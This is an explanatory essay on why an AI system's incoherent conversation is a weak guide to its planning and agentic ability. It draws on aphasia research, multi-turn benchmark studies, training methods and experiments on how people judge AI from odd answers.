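# How conversational incoherence misleads observers about an AI's strategic competence

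## Conversation, planning and the inference from one to the other

People commonly judge an AI system by talking to it. They think it clever if its answers are coherent, and stupid and perhaps harmless if it contradicts itself or answers a question nobody asked. Many AI systems now also do long tasks that involve little conversation, such as repairing software or playing a game against opponents, and how well a system converses may or may not be a good guide to how well it does these tasks.

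In a hypothetical case, a software company uses a language model (a program trained on text to predict and produce more of it) to answer help-desk questions. A customer asks whether she can get a refund on a yearly plan and whether cancelling will delete her files. The model explains the monthly plan instead. It tells her that her files will be kept, then two replies later that they will be deleted, and it ends by apologising for a delivery she never ordered. That afternoon, an engineer at the company gives the same model a 300,000-line program that has begun to lose data. The model runs the program, traces the fault through a dozen files, rewrites them in a workable order and reruns the tests until they pass.

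The customer saw conversational incoherence, which is talk that contradicts itself, loses track of the conversation, misses the question or does not make sense to a human reader. The engineer saw signs of strategic competence, the ability to choose and order actions to reach a goal, including against opponents or over many steps. A system with both has an uneven capability profile, meaning its strengths and weaknesses do not match what humans find easy or hard. Some writers call this a jagged frontier.

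The engineer used the model as an agent, an AI system that acts through tools or over many steps instead of only replying in text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent observes the effects of its actions and adapts to them. It describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model in a loop, passes it tools and tracks its state. So the customer and the engineer used the same model in slightly different systems. Agentic performance means how well an agent completes multi-step tasks. It is scored by the result, in this case whether the program stops losing data, regardless of what the model wrote along the way.

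The customer, who saw only the chat, might conclude from the AI's incoherence that it cannot plan and that it means no harm. The second conclusion rests partly on the first, since an AI that cannot plan cannot plan anything bad. It also rests on a separate assumption, that a speaker who talks inconsistently has no consistent aims. Either reason could be wrong even if the other were right.

People also make the reverse error of mistaking fluent talk for ability. Users of Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, ascribed intelligence and intentions to it. Researchers have studied this error far more than the customer's mistake.

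### Why the inference works on people, and where it fails

The customer's reasoning is sensible when applied to most people. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) points out that everyday sentences depend on the speaker's knowledge, reasoning and goals. Telling somebody "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", for example, requires knowing a rule and making a small deduction from it. Listeners therefore judge a speaker's mind by what the speaker says, and Alan Turing based his 1950 test of machine intelligence on the same habit. Psychologists have also found for more than a century that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Someone who cannot keep a simple story straight for five minutes is therefore, on average, less likely to run a complicated project well.

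But even in people, the ability to plan can survive the loss of language. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke, and its most severe form, global aphasia, leaves a person with little more than a handful of words. Mahowald and colleagues report that people with severe aphasia may still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and navigate complicated social situations.

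Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. They studied two people who had lost much of their brain's language areas to strokes or other injuries, and who scored at or below chance on understanding spoken and written sentences. In one task, the participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7), guessed the hidden rule and tried it on new lists. In another, they picked the shape that completed a pattern, scoring 26 and 25 out of 30. Michalowski writes in *Separating logic and language*, a news report on the study, that the two participants did as well as a comparison group and could convey the rules they had found with gestures or a sketch. Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults working on logic problems, and the areas that respond to sentences showed little or no response.

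Michalowski adds that people commonly mistake these patients' trouble communicating for trouble thinking, although some of the patients still run their family's finances. The customer made the same mistake about the AI.

Not everyone accepts such a clean split. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 stroke survivors with aphasia to 23 without. One task, similar to planning, asked them to arrange shuffled pictures so that they told a story. The group with aphasia earned 35% of the points and the other group 61%, and the gap stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and size of the injury. Scores also correlated weakly with language comprehension (a correlation of 0.27).

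Kean and colleagues know of such correlations and think they have straightforward alternative explanations. An obvious candidate is that a stroke large enough to destroy language often damages nearby functions too. The injuries in Baldo's aphasia group were on average about four times as large, and statistical adjustment for a difference of that size is never quite convincing. Two people who reason well with almost no language are enough to refute the claim that reasoning needs intact language, at least in an adult who once had it, but they don't rule out a tendency for the two to be impaired together. That tendency is loose even in Baldo's own data, where only 5 of the 37 people with aphasia fell in the significantly impaired range on the story task. Anyone who inferred from their impaired speech that they could not reason would have been wrong about most of them.

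Conversely, people with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, keep speaking while they lose ordinary knowledge, such as what colour a pumpkin is. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe the whole pattern as a double dissociation, meaning that each ability can fail while the other survives.

### Formal and functional linguistic competence

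However, aphasia is an imperfect analogy for the help-desk chat, because the model wrote flawless English but misinterpreted the customer's question and its own earlier answer.

Mahowald and colleagues describe this difference as one between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning. An ordinary conversation needs all four. One of their examples of a model's mistake is "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Each sentence is good English, but together they are incoherent.

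Most conversational incoherence in current systems is of this functional kind, which makes the customer's inference stronger than the aphasia cases alone would suggest. An agent that repairs a large program also has to keep track of a changing situation. If the model became incoherent in the chat because it cannot track what has already happened, the same weakness ought to show in the repository. However, functional competence consists of several abilities. In the human brain, different networks handle hard reasoning, long narratives and other people's thoughts, so a failure in one need not affect the others. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged models' functional competence to be good in some domains and poor in others. Some of their examples of weakness, such as GPT-3 failing at three-digit addition, come from models that have long been surpassed, but van Duijn and colleagues still describe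 models' understanding in use as "real but uneven".

They also name two fallacies. The first is "good at language, therefore good at thought", the error people made with Eliza. The second is its contrapositive, "bad at thought, therefore bad at language", which they find among critics who take a model's reasoning mistakes as proof that it is a poor model of language. The customer makes a different inference, from bad at language to bad at thought. This doesn't follow from the first fallacy and needs its own evidence, because even if every fluent speaker thought well, some good thinkers could still speak badly.

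Whether the split exists inside language models at all is a separate matter, and Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested it. They took five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and gave them five formal and five functional tasks. A formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". A functional one was to recall which object was in which box. For each task they looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that does the job. To check a circuit they ran the model on the real sentence but fed everything outside the circuit with signals from an altered one ("The key on the cabinet"). If the model still preferred "are", the circuit held what mattered. They scored this as

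F = (c − b) / (m − b)

where m is the whole model's score on the task, b its score when everything runs on the altered sentence, and c its score when only the circuit gets the real one. They kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

Then they compared circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. So the models have no single language region of the kind neuroscientists report in the brain, and nearly every task uses mostly its own connections. The second was how well one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits did better on tasks of their own type, with a median of 0.11 among formal tasks and 0.14 among functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between types,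 depending on the direction.

These are small effects in small models, on tasks that can be answered in a word or two, and none of the tasks is a conversation or a plan. The most relevant figure for the customer is probably the 0.11 overlap between functional tasks. Two functional abilities shared no more circuitry than a functional and a formal one did, which makes it less safe to infer a failure at one from a failure at another. However, three tasks that all involved keeping track of a situation overlapped more, at 0.27 on average. Shared circuitry is also different from shared success, since better training could improve two abilities together even if they ran on separate circuits.

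van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, had raised a more basic doubt about all such tests. A person with aphasia can show thought without words, by composing music for instance, whereas researchers put nearly every question to a language model in words, so that a wrong answer may come from the wording or from the thinking. Hanna and colleagues went some way to meet this by adding two tasks with no sentences in them, bare sums and the repetition of random symbols, and found the same low overlap with the formal tasks (0.09 on average). Agents offer another way round the difficulty. Code is text too, but whether a repaired program still loses data does not depend on how anyone reads the model's prose.

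### Competence and performance

Mahowald and colleagues say that their use of "competence" differs from its older use in linguistics. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone shows on one occasion under particular conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate this distinction so that it fits machines without assuming that they know things as people do. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Strategic competence is a competence in this sense, and nobody observes it directly.

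Performance can be better or worse than ability. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or do badly because of panic despite knowing the material. In the invented case, the muddled help-desk conversation might be like the panicking student's test if some auxiliary factor (something outside the ability being tested that makes a system fail the test) interfered. The engineer should also be cautious about inferring ability from the successful repair, because if the same bug and its fix were already on a public website, the model may have reproduced the fix from its training data.

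Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily doubting that a success shows real ability but seldom doubting that a failure shows the lack of it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes a related point about grammar tests, where researchers dismiss human errors as performance errors but count a model's errors against its competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this habit "anthropofabulation", measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Researchers could correct it either by excusing some of the model's errors too or by counting the human ones.

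If competence means what a system could do under ideal conditions, a determined admirer can explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf make a narrower claim, that it is a mistake to assume failure *always* shows a missing ability. An excuse for a failure is useful when it names an obstacle that someone can remove. Their example is a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. The company could test its help desk model in the same way, by giving it the customer's full account record and asking it her two questions again. If it answers correctly, the first chat was a poor measure of the model. If it still tells the customer that her files will both stay and go, she has good reason to think it cannot handle her questions, and a weaker reason to wonder how it keeps track of a dozen files.

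## Why a capable model can converse badly

A model that can repair a large program may fail in a chat for several reasons. Only some of these would also hurt its planning, so an observer has to know which one caused a bad conversation before concluding much from it.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

One particularly well-measured cause is that people in conversation give information a bit at a time. The engineer handed over a whole program, with tests that showed whether it worked, but someone chatting often starts with a vague request and adds details as they come to mind.

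Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models do when a task's details are spread over several messages. They took 600 tasks, such as writing a short function, querying a database or solving a school maths problem, and split each into fragments. In one original task, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting only in later messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one fragment per message. The model under test could reply as it liked. On most of the tasks, the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the fragments ran out, so early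 wrong guesses were not penalised in themselves.

Models that scored about 90% when given the whole task in one message averaged 65% when given it in fragments over a conversation. All 15 models got worse on all six kinds of task, and on average they lost 39% of their single-message score. Rewording the task as fragments did little harm, since models that received the same fragments as a list in one message kept 95% of their score.

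To see what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and computed two numbers from the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model averages 60% over ten tasks. It might solve six of them every time and the other four never (aptitude 60, unreliability 0), or it might solve nine of them, each in six or seven runs out of ten (aptitude 90, unreliability 90). The models tested were closer to the second case. Conversation lowered their aptitude by 16% on average and raised their unreliability by 112%, and the best and worst runs at the same task differed by about 50 points.

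Aptitude is a generous measure. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, a model gets full marks if it succeeds in about two of ten runs. Aptitude is therefore a reasonable guide to what a model can do at its best, but a customer gets only one run, and a plan with forty steps needs most of those steps to work.

The main problem seems to be that the model answers too early. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first offered a full answer in the opening fifth scored an average of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, if models wait longer on some than on others. But the explanation fits the other patterns Laban and colleagues found in the transcripts. The model fills a gap with a guess, the guess stays in the conversation as if the user had said it, and later answers grow longer as they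 build on earlier ones.

Restating the facts does not fully undo this. When the simulated user repeated every fragment in one final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still short of the 93% it scored when the conversation began with the complete task. It had all the information in one place by then, so the remaining loss probably came from its own earlier replies. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for unfounded assumptions.

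Models got lost on tasks where one new detail changes the whole answer, but long conversations are not always a problem. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and the models' scores hardly changed. The models could add each new pair of sentences to the translation without altering what was already there.

### Newer models and changes of mind

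The problem has outlasted the models of 2025. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had users revise or redirect their requests partway through and found substantial drops in performance across model families. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 92% when each task was given in one message to 55% when it was split across a conversation.

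They also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it. In one example, the user is buying 4 bags, asks about 2 instead, and decides to stay with 4. The task is unchanged, yet such exchanges lowered the models' accuracy by another 8 percentage points. The rejected suggestion turned up in about 60% of the newly wrong answers. Even two harmless clarifying questions lowered accuracy by 4 points. A model that keeps returning to an option a customer has just turned down looks to her as if it can't think coherently.

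However, the results differed greatly by subject. The table gives the accuracy Chen and colleagues measured for four of the models, first with the whole task in one message and then with it in pieces.

| Model | Code | Maths | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
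| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's score barely drops when a user describes a program piece by piece, but it falls by more than half when the user describes a set of tool calls the same way. It would therefore be wrong to say the model can't follow a conversation. Good performance on code is fragile, though. Two clarifying questions that did not change the task lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on code from 88% to 58%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 99% to 68%.

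The database column matters most for the customer's inference. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on database queries in conversation. One of the seven was Qwen3-8B, a small model that scored only 73% on code even when given the whole task at once. Laban and colleagues had also found that strong and weak models lost similar shares of their scores. If nearly every model gets lost in this kind of conversation, the customer can learn little about a model's ability from seeing it happen.

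### Misread requests and recovered ability

Researchers disagree about what exactly fails. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. They break down the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, over the possible intentions I that the user might have:

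P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a clear request, and P(I | C) describes how it infers the request from the conversation. On this account, only the inference gets worse. Companies train models to be helpful, and a helpful model guesses what a typical user would want instead of asking one question after another. If most of the software company's customers pay monthly, such guessing could explain why its model described the monthly plan to a customer who pays yearly.

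To test the idea, Liu and colleagues put a second model between the user and the first. This mediator rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using rules their system had extracted from a few earlier failures. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete instructions, 48.5% in conversation, and 72.6% in conversation with the mediator, which recovered a little over half the loss. Forgetting was apparently not the main problem, since a memory tool that stored the user's facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. So misreading probably accounts for a large part of the loss. The 20 points that GPT-5.2 did not recover could come from the mediator's own misreadings or from something else.

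Liu and colleagues go further and claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to infer the user's intention. This seems inconsistent with their test, in which the user has revealed every fragment by the end. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) then closed most of the gap by training alone in *Found in Conversation*.

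Their method uses a model as its own teacher. They first train it to hold back while details are missing, and to ask for them where it can. Then they run it in two versions on the same problem. The teacher version gets all the fragments as a list in one message, and the student version gets the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Training pushes the student's probabilities for each next word of the final answer towards the teacher's. Larger models helped to prepare the practice conversations, but none of them supplied a final answer. The researchers measured success with a recovery rate:

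recovery = (after − before) / (single − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the model's conversation scores before and after training, and "single" is the original model's score when given the list in a single message. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's conversation score from 44.7% to 71.7%, a full recovery given its single-message score of 71.5%. Phi-4's conversation score rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, a recovery of 75% given its single-message score of 89.4%. Across five models, the trained versions reached 92–100% of single-message performance.

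Chen, Wu and Leskovec conclude that the gap is "behavioral rather than capability-bound". This is convincing as far as solving the problems goes. Only the model's existing abilities guided the final answers, so training is very unlikely to have taught it new arithmetic. The models trained on maths also improved greatly on database queries and tool calls after another 45 to 201 examples.

Knowing when to wait and which earlier statements still hold is also a skill, and these models showed it only after training. An agent that takes instructions from people who keep changing them would need that skill to plan well. The experiment also covered only models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and relied mainly on simulated users who never corrected themselves. The training that improved the smallest model also lowered its score on the single-message list by 7.6 points.

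These studies show that a model can get lost in a chat and still be able to solve the problem under discussion. That is good evidence against inferring "it could never have done this" from "it lost the thread", but weaker evidence about planning, because none of the studies tested long plans. An agent working alone also accumulates its own earlier text, including wrong guesses, and might get lost in the same way. But it has one advantage over the help-desk model, because a failed test quickly exposes a wrong guess about a program, while a customer may not notice a wrong guess about her account, or may give up without correcting it.

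### Auxiliary factors and excuses

Receiving instructions in pieces can make a capable model perform badly, just as panic can make a capable student do badly in an exam. Millière and Rathkopf call such causes auxiliary factors. They distinguish three kinds in language models, and each could spoil a conversation.

An auxiliary task demand is an ability that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The researcher can instead check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. This direct check often shows more knowledge, because answering the question also requires the ability to judge sentences. Asking a model to explain its plan in a chat has the same drawback, since a poor explanation may come from poor planning or from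 poor explaining.

A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much calculation the model can do before it answers. Models do much better on many problems when they can write reasoning text before answering, though this text is sometimes garbled itself. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that repeats its internal calculations without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few rounds of calculation it preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". A support chat set up to answer within a second or two may have this limit, while an agent that works for hours does not. But extra calculation does not solve the problem of scattered instructions, as the results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 showed.

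In mechanistic interference, one process inside a network disrupts another. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network formed a general method for such sums, but the answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with new sums until further training removed them. A habit of answering at once could similarly interfere with a model's ability to wait for details. This is only an analogy so far, and confirming it would require looking inside the models.

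Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking factors that can make a capable model perform badly. Unequal test conditions make this mistake easy. In one comparison, people outdid language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

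A dispute about analogies shows how observers might make the opposite mistake and excuse every failure. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at letter puzzles, in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter.

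That reply may well be right, but Millière and Rathkopf concede that people also have to keep track of positions. Anyone can test the reply by giving the model an interpreter and rerunning the shuffled puzzles.

Millière and Rathkopf also count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question, which rules out many excuses for poor performance. Whether a conversational demand meets this condition depends on the task. Following a customer's changes of mind is independent of the ability to repair a program, but not of the ability to negotiate a contract, where keeping track of which offers still stand is a large part of the strategy. An agent that keeps reviving rejected offers is therefore bad at negotiating.

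### A different model behind the chat window

When members of the public compare an AI's conversation with its work on long tasks, they are often comparing two different models without knowing it. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, described two groups of people who talk past each other about AI. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, one group has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes. The other uses the newest models professionally, in coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, and has seen them restructure whole programs on their own. Karpathy said that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best Codex model worked coherently for an hour.

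The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, two years earlier. He thought many people would not realize this and would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

The error in this example was treating two products from one company as the same system. The model that conversed badly was weak, and its mistakes were fair evidence of its own ability but almost no evidence of Codex's. The example is often presented as a case of uneven ability, but explaining it doesn't require a gap between talking and planning.

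The example is also out of date. OpenAI replaced the old voice model in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that executives acknowledged that lack of access to the best models had limited users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the new voice model handles the conversation itself and keeps talking while a stronger model, initially GPT-5.5, works on harder questions. Free users get a smaller version of the voice model, and the older voice modes remain available for video and screen sharing.

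The new arrangement creates another way to misjudge a system, because the talk and much of the thinking now come from different models inside one product. Willison (2026) tested the product before release and found that it kept interrupting him to laugh at things that weren't jokes, apparently including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He found the interruptions rude and reported them, and OpenAI seems to have made them less likely. A listener might reasonably have thought the whole system foolish, but the fault was presumably in the part that decides when to speak, not in GPT-5.5.

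Older voice systems had comparable faults. Some passed speech through three models in a row and could lose information between them. Others mistook a short pause for the end of the user's turn. A system that interrupts halfway through a question may well answer the wrong question, however capable its model is.

### Training on tasks with checkable results

Karpathy's other explanation does concern a single model that is better at long technical tasks than at conversation. In posts collected by Willison (2026), Karpathy describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which he says became a major stage of training in 2025. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that passed. For this to work, the model must be able to start again from scratch, make many attempts efficiently, and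 get an automatic score for each. Software with tests meets all three conditions. Advice, everyday writing and a reassuring answer about a refund are much harder to score.

Karpathy adds that businesses pay more for technical work, so the largest part of a company's team concentrates on improving it. If he is right, this focus doesn't weaken a model's planning and may even improve it, at least for plans whose results a program can check. The model learns to break problems into steps and to go back when a step fails, while its conversation improves more slowly. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Four months earlier he had found them unhelpful for a project of his own.

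His account is informed opinion, not an experiment, and the results on split tasks support only part of it. As he would predict, the newer models coped best with conversation when the task was coding. But a program can also check a database query, a tool call or the answer to a school maths problem, and the same models did far worse on these once the task came in pieces. So checkable results are evidently not enough, and what the models have practised probably matters more. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on conversational and agentic coding may have made the models more robust at coding in conversation.

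If practice matters most, companies could narrow the gap fairly quickly by training models on conversations that have a definite right outcome. A refund chat has one if someone has recorded what the customer is entitled to. OpenAI already tests its voice models on simulated telecom support calls with many turns, and reports that the new model does better than its predecessor.

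## How people judge an AI's ability from a strange answer

The help-desk customer can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or failed only because her details arrived in pieces. She sees that it got something simple wrong, and most people will judge the whole system from one such answer. Several groups of researchers have measured how people make that judgment.

### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) attribute reactions like hers to human projection, the assumption that what is hard, easy or reasonable for people is also hard, easy or reasonable for an AI. Their model starts with how people judge one another. An observer assumes that a test-taker has a single level of ability and that a task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is therefore stronger evidence of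 high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

Suppose an observer thinks a test-taker is equally likely to be able or weak. The observer expects an able test-taker to solve 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak test-taker to solve 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The last column of the table is calculated from these invented numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

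| Result | Chance if able | Chance if weak | Belief that the test-taker is able (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Solves an easy task | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Solves a hard task | 60% | 20% | 75% |

A weak test-taker is ten times as likely as an able one to fail the easy task, but only twice as likely to fail the hard task. These figures are likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Failing the easy task therefore lowers the observer's expectations for other tasks more than failing the hard task does. The observer initially gives the test-taker a 40% chance of solving a new hard task. That chance falls to 24% after a failure on an easy task, but only to 33% after a failure on a hard task.

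Projection enters when the test-taker is an AI and the observer has to guess what it finds difficult:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the degree of projection. If 5% of people fail a question, the AI fails it half the time, and λ is 0.8, the observer treats it as a question the AI should fail only 14% of the time. Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ from the observer's uncertainty:

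λ = s² / (s² + h²)

where s is the amount of noise in the observer's own impression of what the AI finds hard, and h is how far the observer expects the AI's difficulties to differ from a person's. Someone who has hardly used an AI has a large s, and so falls back on what people find hard.

Judging an AI by how hard people find a task can be badly misleading. Suppose an able AI fails 20% of all tasks and a weak one fails 50%, regardless of how hard people find them. One failure of any kind should then lower the observer's belief that the AI is able from 50% to 29%. An observer who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI and sees it fail an easy task lowers that belief to 9%. So the customer is right to think less of the model after a bad answer, but she goes too far if she marks it down further because a person would have found her question easy.

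Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. A typical user knows very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so human performance is a natural first guess. Judging an AI task by task, without that guess, would be more accurate in the end but might take much longer. Projection does more harm the less an AI's difficulties match people's.

### Mathematics problems

To test whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which an AI's success didn't depend on how hard humans found them. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong under test conditions. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed roughly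 one problem in five, whether people found the problems easy or hard.

The researchers then paid 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of having solved each of ten problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and almost 7 for the person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Its real success rate was about the same throughout, and they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

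People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as someone very good at maths. Their expectations fell more slowly with difficulty for ChatGPT than for a person. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-takers, expectations of those test-takers fell at almost exactly the same rate as expectations of ChatGPT. The slower fall for ChatGPT therefore may not mean that people project only partly.

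Next, each participant estimated ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and estimated again. As the model predicts, failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one, but the effect was modest. Dreyfuss and Raux's results imply a difference of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 13 points between easy and hard successes. The design may have understated the difference for failures, because participants were always predicting a hard problem and may have thought a failure on an easy one less relevant.

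ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. Newer models get nearly all school maths problems right when the whole task comes in one message, so they might fail too few to show any pattern. The experiment's findings about people could still hold wherever an AI's failures don't match what people find difficult.

### The "black box"

Dreyfuss and Raux also asked whether people stop projecting once they have seen enough results. In theory they may not. Suppose a firm can give an AI easy tasks, hard tasks, both or neither, and it projects fully. If the AI outdoes people on hard tasks, the firm concludes that it must be better at easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than people on one kind, the firm concludes that it is worse at both. Using the AI for only one kind of task is therefore never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. Using it for nothing is always stable, because the firm then sees no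 results that could change its mind. Similarly, a customer who gives up on a chatbot after one bad conversation won't see any later answers that could change their mind.

In the experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

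For half the participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo, and gave answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing. For the other half, it was called a "black box", and the instructions described it without any human reference. At the end, everyone chose who should do a final batch. Of the 59 people who had worked with Morgan, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 who had worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group.

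The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which explains part of the difference, but the effect remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations. The rise in good decisions is less certain. It did not appear in an earlier sample of 309 people, many of whom misjudged which problems were hard. It appeared only after the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

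Still, the result suggests that presentation affects how people judge a model. A company that gives its help-desk model a first name and has it apologise encourages customers to judge it as they would a clerk.

### Equally useless answers

The study closest to the customer's experience used a real chatbot called Dewey, which answers questions for the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question that best matches a parent's question and shows its answer. People have checked all the answers, so the advice is sound, but Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

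One parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back would be as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but a person would be much more likely to make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for such contrasts, in pairs where two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. Five pairs remained in which the two answers were equally useless but one was clearly more reasonable.

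The researchers then showed current and expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for 451 participants and unreasonable ones for 454. After each conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. The estimate fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, or about 15 people and 6 people.

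Both groups judged the same chatbot, and its accuracy didn't depend on which mistakes they saw, so their estimates could not both be right. Dewey's users found most of its answers very useful. The baby-food answer came from a fault in matching one text to another, and didn't mean Dewey's other advice was worse.

This is good evidence that a strange answer lowers people's opinion of an AI more than an ordinary wrong one does. But the same answer could be a warning sign in a system that works differently from Dewey. If a model has to reason its way to an answer about car seats and talks about baby food instead, it may have lost track of the question.

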